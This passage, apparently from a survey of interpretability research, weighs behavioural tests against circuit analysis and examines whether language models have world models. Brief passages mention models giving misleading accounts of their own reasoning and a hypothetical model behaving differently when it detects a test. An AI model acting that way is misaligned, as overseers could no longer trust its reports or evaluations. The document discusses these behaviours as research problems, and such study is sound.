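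McCoy and colleagues wrote sentence pairs for which such rules give the wrong answer. For example, "The nurse behind the pilot laughed" contains "the pilot laughed", but it does not mean that the pilot laughed. The models, including BERT, one of the best at the time, did well on the standard test, but on these pairs their accuracy fell far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers needed no access to the models' internals to show this.

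The method is still current, although those models are long out of date. Forced detours exposed the weakness of the taxi model trained on shortest paths, and an adversary got chess models that had seemed almost perfect to make illegal moves.

This approach has two limits. First, researchers have to guess in advance which heuristic a model might use, just as they had to choose the categories of rule for arithmetic neurons. Second, a model that passes may have learned another heuristic that also works on the new examples, rather than the general rule. For instance, training a model on misleading pairs like those above could teach it to rely on phrases such as "behind the pilot" without teaching it grammar.

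### The case for starting with behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that internal findings are too fragile to answer the main questions about language models unless researchers anchor them in behaviour. They direct this argument at attempts to find beliefs, desires and intentions inside models, but much of it also applies to circuits.

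They describe a common procedure in which researchers list the features of a belief, such as being mostly accurate, fitting with other beliefs and guiding behaviour, and then look for an internal state with those features. They object that other states can have the same features. For example, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. What she accepts changes with the practical stakes, but what she believes should change only with the evidence. Telling the two apart requires watching what she does in different situations, and a probe trained on true and false sentences is too coarse to make that distinction.

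They also borrow a comparison from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish sense their surroundings through electric fields. Researchers had been stimulating the fish's whole body, but observations of hunting fish showed that prey produces much narrower signals. When the researchers applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

Friedman and Duede therefore recommend testing models across many conditions by varying their training, the prompts, the available tools and the length of the conversation. They want these tests to be severe, meaning that a model would almost certainly fail them if the hypothesis were false. By this standard, a single three-digit sum is a much better test of whether a program carries than the 8,100 two-digit sums, which are useless because the rule list gets them all right without carrying.

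The argument is convincing about where research should start. A circuit for a badly chosen task explains little, and the boxes study shows how useful it is to test an internal finding on new prompts. But the argument does not show that behavioural evidence can replace internal evidence. In the fish example, researchers learned which signal to use by observing behaviour, but they still had to study the nervous system to find the filter. Friedman and Duede accept that mechanistic work is worth pursuing, although they do not expect it to provide the largest part of the explanation.

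They also concede that behaviour in one setting may not predict behaviour in another, and regard the resulting slow progress as a virtue. But this problem is what leads people to study models' internals. Severe testing applies to both behavioural and circuit-level evidence. Swapping a supposed carry is not a severe test if a flexible mapping can make the swap work in any network, but removing the carry and predicting which sums will fail may be one.

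### Telling equally accurate models apart

Circuit analysis could add to behavioural tests by distinguishing equally accurate models, predicting failures, locating a cause that researchers can change, and checking a model's account of itself. The evidence is strongest for the first of these. In permutation tracking, for example, probes and patching distinguished two mechanisms in models that were equally accurate on sequences of the training length.

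Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested this idea on a much larger group of models. (This first author is Victoria Li, unrelated to the two earlier studies by Kenneth Li and Belinda Li.) They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Every training string was compatible with two rules. The counting rule accepts a string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. A third rule, which looks only at the first bracket, turned up unexpectedly:

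| String | Counting | Nesting | First bracket | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Accept | Accept | Accept | Yes |
| (()( | Reject | Reject | Accept | Yes |
|)( | Accept | Reject | Accept | No |
| ))(( | Accept | Reject | Reject | No |

All 270 models got at least 99 per cent of ordinary test strings right, so it was almost impossible to tell from their test accuracy which rule they had learned. On strings like the last two, 66 models followed the counting rule perfectly, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90 per cent of the time. Another 18 judged strings by the first bracket. They can't have used that heuristic on ordinary strings, because it accepts many wrong ones. The researchers suspect that the models learned it early in training and never lost it, but learned to suppress it on familiar strings. They found the heuristic by grouping the models' answers to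 unfamiliar strings, so a behavioural test can sometimes reveal a heuristic that nobody was looking for.

The researchers then tried to identify the nesting models from their attention on ordinary strings alone. They looked for heads that, at the end of the string, distinguish positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones from other positions. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the unfamiliar strings. Of the models that mostly followed the rule, 68 per cent had such a head.

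The 96 per cent is less impressive if most of the 180 models followed the nesting rule anyway, and hardly any of the two-layer models showed a clear preference for counting. But the link held among models of the same depth, and the researchers report that attention patterns improved on predictions from the training settings alone. A second experiment used 79 models that turned English statements into questions. The presence of a head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary predicted whether a model would use grammatical structure on unfamiliar sentences, with 76 per cent precision and 85 per cent recall.

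However, the heads did not always help produce the behaviour they predicted. When the researchers forced all heads in the bracket models to spread their attention evenly, models with one type of nesting head followed the nesting rule less often, as expected. Models with the other, more common type followed it more often, so their original attention patterns had been making them break the rule more. In the question experiment, removing the attention pattern changed almost nothing.

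A good predictor therefore need not be part of the mechanism, just as a barometer can forecast rain without causing it. Li and colleagues consider prediction worthwhile in itself. That is reasonable if the aim is only to decide which model to trust, but the head would be a poor target for someone who wanted to change the rule.

The even-attention test reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). A part that seems unimportant on familiar inputs may therefore matter a great deal on new ones. This is a problem for circuit analysis in general, because researchers usually ablate parts on the kind of inputs they used to find the circuit, where backup parts may hide the damage.

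### Predicting failures

Predicting which answers will be wrong is harder than sorting models by rule, but the study of boxes did it in most of its tests. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried a more general method on five tasks, mostly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two amounts. Earlier work proposed an algorithm that compares the price with each amount, and found activations that seem to hold the results. To judge a new answer, Huang and colleagues copy these activations into the model's runs on other prompts that it is known to answer correctly. If the model has compared the prices properly, the copied results should change the other answers as they would under the algorithm. If the effect is erratic, the model probably reached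 the new answer in some other way, and the answer is more likely to be wrong.

Each score is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer is rated above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Changing how currency was written in the prompts lowered the model's accuracy from 96 to 91 per cent. The method scored 0.856 at detecting the errors, while the model's own confidence, measured by the probabilities of its output tokens, scored at most 0.631. The method did best on eight of ten such changes to the tasks.

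The method worked less well where researchers knew less about the mechanism. On ordinary multiple-choice questions from many subjects, it scored 0.785, compared with 0.810 for the model's confidence. Huang and colleagues point out that these questions share little except their format, so the proposed algorithm covers only a small part of what the model does. They also found activations in early layers that strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly. The model probably computes these activations correctly whether or not its final answer is right.

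A study of arithmetic had more mixed results. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) found that models generalise better between two ways of writing a problem when both engage the same internal units. But a much simpler measure, the entropy of the model's output at the point where it commits to an answer, predicted correct answers at least as well. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. The circuits still added some information, but the researchers have no theory of why the circuits predict success and do not link them to any algorithm. Entropy would often be the better choice for someone who only wants a warning that an answer may be wrong.

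Circuits have also predicted how well image classifiers handle new styles of picture. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, extract a separate circuit for each class of object and compare the circuits across styles:

score = average similarity of circuits for the same class − average similarity of circuits for different classes

If a model's circuits for "dog" in photographs and in sketches have a similarity of 0.8, but its circuits for "dog" and "horse" have a similarity of only 0.3, the model seems to recognise dogs in much the same way in both styles. Across 48 classifiers, rankings by a score based on this comparison had a correlation of 0.88 with rankings by accuracy on an unfamiliar style. A standard measure that compares activations instead of circuits reached 0.58.

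The proof that the score ranks models correctly assumes that models which generalise better have higher scores. The researchers checked this assumption on their classifiers but did not prove it. The 48 classifiers came from four architectures, so some of the correlation may reflect differences between architectures. A method that works for seven classes of object may not work for a language model, whose tasks rarely divide into a few fixed classes.

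None of these studies shows that circuits in a large language model predict failures on new inputs better than held-out accuracy. The bracket study comes closest, because all its models had nearly the same held-out accuracy, but those models were tiny. Huang and colleagues compared their method with confidence scores and probes rather than with held-out accuracy, because held-out accuracy is a single number for a whole test and cannot identify individual errors.

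Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, point out that most circuit studies of reasoning use base models, which have been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. A wrong answer can be a good continuation, as when a textbook prints one to explain the mistake, so a base model's errors need not be failed attempts at the right answer. Chan and colleagues argue that findings about base models' reasoning may not apply to the models that people use. Further training could leave a circuit for addition intact, but researchers would have to check this before using the circuit to predict a commercial model's mistakes.

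### Finding a cause that can be changed

A behavioural test can show that a model makes a mistake, but not which part of the model to change. In 2024 the research laboratory Transluce studied a well-known mistake, in which language models often gave 9.11 as larger than 9.8. Its researchers used a tool called Monitor, which Steinhardt describes in *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*. Monitor uses other AI models to describe in words what makes each neuron active, and these descriptions are at least as good as those people write.

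Transluce reported that when a model wrongly said 9.11 is larger than 9.8, the active neurons included groups for the September 11 attacks and for Bible verses, and that switching such neurons off helped the model answer correctly. The connection makes sense because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and September 11 comes after September 8. The model may have been comparing the parts after the decimal point as whole numbers.

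An ordinary test could also have revealed that rule by asking the model to compare 9.8 with 9.2, which the rule gets right, and 7.9 with 7.10, which it gets wrong. Finding the neurons adds a possible reason for the mistake and something to switch off. But a description such as "Bible verses" may be too narrow, since software version numbers, where 9.11 also follows 9.8, could activate the same neurons. Comparing 812.8 with 812.11 could test this. No book of the Bible has 812 chapters, so if the neurons respond only to possible verses, they should not activate and the model should make the mistake less often.

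Other interventions have corrected more errors. Copying activations from a successful run repaired most failed sums in the Llama-3 models, but such a run would not be available in practice. Erasing the tag for removed objects corrected many failures in the study of boxes, but erasing it everywhere would presumably make the model name objects that had in fact been removed. Circuit analysis can therefore identify a cause of errors that researchers can change, but these studies do not show that changing it would improve the model overall.

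### Checking a model's account of itself

Friedman and Duede warn that models often give misleading reports of how they reached their answers, though asking for a report is the simplest way to find out. Behavioural tests can catch some false reports. For example, an explanation is incomplete if adding a hint to the question changes the model's answer but the explanation doesn't mention the hint.

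Behavioural tests cannot expose a false report of a model's method when the reported method and the real one give the same answers. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of an addition described carrying a one, but the attribution graph showed a different method, which the answer could not reveal. This is the clearest example of what circuits add to behavioural tests, but it is a single example, and checking a report about a long piece of written reasoning would be much harder.

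A model that behaves differently when it detects a test would be a harder case. Friedman and Duede raise this as a problem for behavioural research, since more tests of the same kind would not help if the model recognised those too. An internal sign that the model had detected a test would be very useful, but the circuits for sums, board games and capital cities do not provide one. To find one, researchers would first need examples in which they knew that a model had recognised a test and changed its behaviour.

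## Whether circuits can settle the world-model debate

Circuit analysis has done best on narrow questions, such as which of two mechanisms a particular model uses to track three objects. Whether language models have world models is a much broader question. People who disagree about it mostly accept the same experimental results but draw different conclusions from them, partly because they mean different things by "world model".

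### Four positions

Melanie Mitchell was unimpressed by the first evidence from Othello-GPT because the original probes were powerful enough to compute the board state themselves. Results from simpler linear probes made her reconsider, and she and several collaborators tried to disprove them but failed. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, she still concludes that there is no strong evidence for abstract world models in language models. The best evidence comes from transformers trained on one narrow domain, and even their predictions may come from a huge collection of heuristics.

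The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is more sceptical. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world* (2025), he argues that language models lack world models and that this explains many of their errors. His main example is chess. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but tried to make that move in a game. The newer model o3 illegally tried to move a pawn that was shielding its king from attack. Marcus infers that such models can repeat the rules but have no reliable representation of the board to apply them to. In a second essay, *LLMs are not like you and me*, he adds that they cannot reliably use an abstract model even when given one, such as the rules of chess. He again contrasted language models with world models in December 2025, in Marketplace's *Large language models versus world models*.

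Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, take nearly the opposite view. They reject the idea that language models rely only on statistics about word sequences or, at best, on heuristics based on shallow correlations. In their view, findings from inside the models make this idea "increasingly untenable". They distinguish three kinds of understanding:

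- conceptual understanding, in which a model connects many descriptions of one thing to a single internal feature;
- state-of-the-world understanding, in which it connects features into facts and keeps track of changes;
- principled understanding, in which it replaces memorised facts with a compact circuit, as the modular-addition networks did.

But Beckmann and Queloz do not think that models understand as people do. The more sophisticated mechanisms exist alongside crude heuristics, and a model may use several very different mechanisms in parallel for the same task. Beckmann and Queloz therefore recommend asking which mechanisms a model uses for a given task, not whether language models in general understand.

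In their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) take a position between these views. They accept that Othello-GPT has a world model in a minimal sense, but consider it more controversial whether language models exploit real-world structure in the same way. They also warn against a "redescription fallacy", which is to infer that a model can do nothing but predict tokens from the fact that it was trained to predict them. The training objective does not describe everything the trained model does.

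### Competing definitions

For Mitchell, a world model captures something causal and abstract about the world, not just a large set of statistical associations. It should also be relevant to the system's tasks and "algorithmically efficient", meaning the system can use it without too much work. She thinks Othello-GPT's representation of the board is causal and relevant, but nobody has shown it to be abstract or efficient. If the network relies on rules for particular squares, for example, it could not easily adapt to a 10 × 10 board.

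Marcus defines world models as persistent, stable and updatable internal representations of a set of entities. His examples include a database of people and their addresses, and an ant's record of its own position as it wanders. Such a model may be incomplete or slightly wrong, but it has to be stable enough to trust.

Kenneth Li, the first author of the Othello-GPT study, later helped to write a more formal definition. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, start from the idea behind probes. For Othello, the world is a game in progress, the input is the list of moves, and the proposed world model is the state of the 64 squares. The network contains this model if

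g(activations) = φ(game)

where φ picks out the part of the world that the network models, here the board, and g reads the same thing from the activations. Both functions must come from a class of simple functions chosen in advance. Otherwise g could do all the work, as an overly flexible probe can. The equation only has to hold approximately.

Because many trivial cases satisfy this equation, Li and colleagues add further conditions:

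- The world model is learned if no equally simple function can read it from the input.
- It is emergent if no equally simple function can read it from the output.
- It is causal if it determines some aspect of the output, and causally complete if it determines the whole output.

They do not require the network to represent the results of actions. A representation of the current state is enough.

Millière and Buckner's minimal definition is similar. It requires that the relations among a system's internal states mirror relations in the world, and that the system's success depend on this match. They also consider two stricter requirements. The first is global coherence, the standard behind the taxi-route tests. A globally coherent model respects the constraints of the whole domain and treats equivalent situations as equivalent. The second is that the system can use its world model "offline",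 for instance to simulate several possible futures before choosing a move.

These definitions give different verdicts on the same network:

| A world model must be | Does Othello-GPT have one? |
|---|---|
| Causal, abstract and easy to use | Causal, but nobody has shown the rest |
| Persistent, stable and updatable | Unclear, because it may largely rebuild the board after each move |
| Simple to read, learned, emergent and causal | Yes, approximately, but not causally complete |
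| Similar in structure to the world, and needed for success | Yes |
| Coherent across sequences of moves | Almost perfectly if trained on random games, but not if trained on championship games |
| Usable for simulating possible futures | No evidence that it is |

The third verdict follows from experiments described earlier. The network's board representation is learned, because probes did much worse on an untrained network. It is emergent, because different board positions can allow the same legal moves, and causal, because editing it changed the predictions. But it is probably not causally complete, because late in the game the network often computes the legal moves before probes can read all the squares.

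Marcus calls Othello the only solid case he has seen of a generative system that reliably maintains and uses a full model of even modest complexity. The case is less clear by his own definition, because the network has too few layers to update a single complete board move by move.

Millière and Buckner treat evidence for a bag of heuristics as a reason to doubt that Othello-GPT is globally coherent. But the version trained on random games passed the coherence tests almost perfectly, even though it seems to compute the board with many local rules. Coherence depends on the results of a computation, whereas abstraction in Mitchell's sense depends on how briefly one can describe that computation.

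Mitchell's example of a larger board is also a difficult test of abstraction, because Othello-GPT has no tokens for the extra squares and could not play on them even if it had learned a short general rule. A fairer test would add those tokens and measure how much extra training the network needs. A network that had learned a general rule should need much less than one that had to learn separate rules for every new square.

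### From heuristics to no world model

The sceptical argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A bag of heuristics explains the model's accuracy.
2. A bag of heuristics is not a world model.
3. Therefore, the model has no world model.

Researchers have not fully established the first premise even for Othello-GPT, because they have traced only one rule for disc ownership in detail. Most of the evidence for language models comes from arithmetic, which is a poor test because a sum describes hardly any situation for a model to represent. A model that adds with heuristics might still track the characters in a story.

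The second premise does not distinguish between two kinds of heuristics. One ship's navigator might estimate the ship's position with rules of thumb about its speed, the current and the look of the coast, mark the estimate on a chart, and use the chart to choose a course. Another might have no chart, only a list of rules such as "when the lighthouse is on the left, turn right". Both rely on heuristics, but only the first has a representation of where the ship is. If someone secretly moved the mark on the chart, the first navigator would choose a different course.

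Othello-GPT resembles the first navigator, at least for most of the game. The rule for a move on A4 relabels squares on an internal board, and later neurons use that board to find legal moves. A model that linked patterns of recent moves directly to legal moves would resemble the second navigator. "Bag of heuristics" describes both kinds of model, so we cannot tell from the phrase alone whether a model represents the state of its world.

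The premise is more plausible under Mitchell's definition, because a long list of unrelated local rules is not abstract. But under that definition, the argument shows only that the model has no abstract world model. To conclude that it has no world model at all, a sceptic would have to switch definitions partway through the argument.

Using heuristics does not by itself rule out having a world model, because people use heuristics too. Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which people more readily accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion. People also find a logic puzzle easier when it is about under-age drinkers than about letters and numbers. Language models show similar effects. The blogger Scott Alexander goes further in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, suggesting that people's world models are themselves messy patterns of thought that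 approximate a neat formal model when they work well.

Mitchell agrees that people probably mix abstract models with heuristics, but suspects that the mixture is different in language models. People have limited memory and energy and live in changing surroundings, so they may need abstract models because they cannot learn enormous numbers of specific rules. A large neural network is less constrained. Mitchell says this is a guess, but it is a good reason not to treat human and machine heuristics as equivalent. The comparison with people shows that heuristics and world models can coexist, but it does not show that they do in any particular language model.

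The two premises are also not enough to establish the conclusion, because a model could get most answers from heuristics and use a world model for the rest. Li and colleagues suggest that many neural networks may work this way. Millière and Buckner describe a related example in which language models had a general circuit for syllogisms, but other parts of the network could override it when the conclusion conflicted with familiar facts. A wrong answer would therefore not show that the general circuit was missing.

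Marcus argues from failures instead of heuristics, reasoning that a system with a proper model of the board would not keep making illegal moves. But a model can have an accurate map and still lose track of its position, as the taxi model seems to have done on long journeys. It could also represent the board correctly but fail to use that representation when choosing a move. His argument works better if the definition of a world model includes reliability, since frequent illegal moves then count against one whatever their cause. Finding an accurate board inside the network would not then show that it has a world model, because the network would still not be using that board reliably.

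His chess examples also date from 2025, so they cannot show how well newer models play. He claims that nobody has systematically derived world models outside Othello, but he overlooks work that meets looser definitions of a world model, including the work on maze-solving transformers.

### From probes and edits to a world model

The opposing argument, which also needs testing, is that a model has a world model because a probe can read the state of the world from its activations and editing the encoded state changes the output appropriately.

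A successful probe may reflect the input more than anything the network has learned. Li and colleagues point out that simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of gender, geography and the relation between countries and capitals. Researchers have found linear representations of places and dates in language models, but it would take more work to show that the models learned these representations instead of inheriting them from the text.

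The same problem arises with moving systems. Floris Takens proved that a sufficiently long series of single measurements usually contains enough information to reconstruct the whole system. A network that predicts the next measurement may therefore appear to have discovered the hidden system when its input already contained an equivalent description. Similarly, a linear probe for the force on a planet might work on the planet's raw positions, because adding and subtracting three successive positions gives its recent acceleration. Researchers should confirm that the probe does worse on the raw positions before concluding that the network learned about forces.

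An edit that works is better evidence, but its size and scope matter. Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model said it was the bridge. This shows that the feature can influence the output, but the model was far from its normal operation. The feature's selective response is better evidence that it stands for the bridge. A smaller edit that corrected a mistake about the bridge would help show how the model normally uses the feature.

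Li and colleagues discuss an older example of limited scope, a neuron in a network trained to predict the next character in product reviews. Fixing the neuron's value at zero made the network write negative reviews, and fixing it at one made the reviews positive. The neuron meets their definition of a model of the reviewer's sentiment, but it does not determine which words the network will write. Someone who expects a world model to include products, people and events would think this one covers very little.

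Even a perfect representation of the current state may not include the rules for how that state changes. On the scale Mitchell borrows from Jacob Andreas, probes and edits may show that a network has a map, but an orrery or a simulator can also be used to predict what will happen next. To show that a model has an orrery or a simulator, researchers would have to insert a state, give the model an action, and check whether the internal state changes correctly, as in the street tests on the taxi model.

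The conclusion is harder to extend from these networks to language models, because Othello-GPT needs the board for nearly every prediction, while a language model can often predict the next word without tracking a situation. Li and colleagues cite a study in which Belinda Li, Nye and Andreas gave a tuned language model English descriptions of a series of actions and found internal representations of the resulting state. The accuracy was well above chance but far from perfect, and there was no evidence that the representations mattered for text on other subjects. Li and colleagues call this a local world model, and they suspect that researchers will find nothing more general in general-purpose systems.

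### What a general agent must contain

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue for world models without using probes or circuits. They prove that an observer can reconstruct a model of a sufficiently capable agent's environment from the agent's choices of action. They define a world model as an approximation of the transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. A representation of the current state alone would not meet this definition.

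To see how the reconstruction works, suppose that a door opens 70 per cent of the times a robot pushes it. We tell the robot to push the door 100 times, but first to choose a goal by raising a hand. The left hand means that the door has to open at most 50 times, and the right hand means that it has to open more than 50 times. A competent robot will raise its right hand. If we change the number to 90, it will raise its left. By trying different numbers, we find that it switches at about 70, so we can infer that the door opens about 70 per cent of the time. We need only see which hand the robot raises, without looking inside it or watching it push the door.

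The theorem makes this precise for agents that pursue goals consisting of up to n steps in a fixed order, or a choice between such sequences. Let δ be the agent's maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent, and P the true probability of some transition. The error of the reconstructed probability is then at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For the door, P is 0.7. If the robot has a failure rate of 10 per cent and can handle goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most about 0.07. If it can handle goals of up to 10,001 steps, the bound falls to about 0.007, and even a failure rate of 90 per cent raises it only to about 0.02. An agent that pursues very long goals with some success must therefore contain detailed information about its environment. But an agent that is fallible or has a limited horizon need not have learned about very rare events.

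Richens and colleagues also proved that the result does not extend to agents that optimize only for the immediate outcome of an action. If such a robot pushes the door instead of knocking, we can infer that pushing is more likely to open it, but not how much more likely.

The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its probabilities do not change over time, and that every state is reachable from every other. It also assumes that the agent can see the full state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes the last two assumptions. For agents that choose partly at random, his proof requires a failure rate below one half, and the reconstruction is less accurate. He also shows that an agent need only be competent at a much smaller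 set of goals than the original theorem required.

The theorem does not apply to Othello-GPT, which accepts no goals. Othello also violates one of the theorem's assumptions, because players never remove discs and so can never return to an earlier board. A language model that acts as an agent does accept goals, but the theorem supports no conclusion about it until someone shows that it is competent at the required goals in a particular environment.

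The argument also cannot be used to tell an algorithm from a bag of heuristics. The reconstruction uses only the agent's choices, so it would work equally well on an impossibly large table that listed the right action for every goal and history. Li and colleagues deliberately exclude such systems, arguing that a program that predicted tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a stored list would not have a model of the game in any useful sense. For Richens and colleagues, however, a sufficiently capable table would contain a world model because it contains the information needed to simulate the environment.

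A sceptic who accepts the theorem's definition of a world model cannot say that a bag of heuristics lacks one however well it performs, because heuristics that achieved long enough goals would contain an accurate world model. But a supporter cannot use the theorem to show that an agent consults an internal model when it acts. Marcus discusses what appears to be this work in a footnote. He finds it interesting but doubts that a function for predicting the next state would be enough for general intelligence. He wants representations of particular entities and their properties, as in a physics engine.

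### Where circuits help

Once researchers choose a definition of a world model, circuit analysis can often show whether a model meets it in a particular task. It can distinguish a model with an internal chart from one that goes straight from cues to actions. It can also help explain mistakes. Millière and Buckner suggest a test for cases where a model follows a singular subject with a plural verb. Researchers check whether the activations encode the subject as plural, change that encoding to singular, and see whether the verb becomes singular. If it does, a wrong representation probably caused the error.

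The same test could make the argument about chess more precise. When a language model tries an illegal move, researchers could check whether the move would be legal on the board that the model represents internally. If it would be, and if correcting that board also corrects the move, the model was using an inaccurate internal board. If the internal board is already right, the error comes from how the model uses it. If repeated searches with several methods find no board, the case for Marcus's explanation becomes stronger, although failed searches cannot prove that no board exists.

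Internal evidence can also show whether a language model uses the same machinery for different tasks, as it should if it has one general model of some part of the world. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, studied this for theory of mind (working out what others believe or want) and pragmatics (understanding what speakers mean beyond their literal words). Across 48 language models, accuracy on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.68. Accuracy on theory of mind predicted accuracy on pragmatics better than tests of general language ability did, which suggests that the correlation doesn't simply reflect better models being better at everything.

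Tsvilodub and colleagues then used a method from neuroscience to look for shared units inside the models. They compared activity on control stories with activity on stories that require theory of mind, such as one about a man who does not know that someone has moved his keys. The units whose activity differed most became candidates for causal tests. They report suggestive evidence that the two abilities share internal mechanisms. Shared units are not enough to show that a language model represents other minds, because both abilities might depend on units that help it follow a story. Researchers could test this by changing what the units encode about a character's belief and checking whether the answers to both kinds of question change to match.

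### What circuits leave open

No experiment can show which definition of a world model is correct, because the choice depends on what people want to know. Correcting a model's mistakes requires a state that can be edited, while predicting how an agent will cope with a blocked road requires coherence or a good transition function. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues similarly that there is no single true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without treating one level as the real mechanism, and researchers should judge descriptions of a network by how well they support explanation, prediction and intervention. Several descriptions may also fit the same interventions, as the small XOR network showed.

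Circuits alone also cannot settle what an internal state represents. Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation, such as a direction in the activations, from its content, which is what it stands for. Experiments can find the vehicle and measure what activates it, but the content is harder to establish. Suppose a cell in a frog's brain fires for flies and occasionally for bees. Firing for a bee is an error if the cell represents flies, but not if it represents "fly or bee". Many philosophers choose between these interpretations by looking at the cell's function, meaning what evolution or learning shaped it to detect.

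For language models, this leads to a dispute about training. Millière and Buckner note that next-word prediction seems poorly suited to giving internal states the function of representing the world beyond the text. They describe an argument by Mollo and Millière that later training on human preferences can do so, because it rewards answers for being factually accurate. People who disagree about this argument could agree on every detail of a circuit and still disagree about whether it represents Texas or only the use of the word "Texas".

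A finding about one task also cannot establish what a language model does on every other task. One clear world model would disprove the claim that language models never have any, but it would not show that the same model keeps track of a chessboard, a company's accounts or the plot of a novel. Researchers could draw a random sample from a defined set of tasks, run the same probes and interventions on each, and report the share in which the model represents the relevant state and uses it. The result would apply only to that set of tasks and that definition of a world model, but it would replace a yes-or-no answer about the whole model with a number that others could check.
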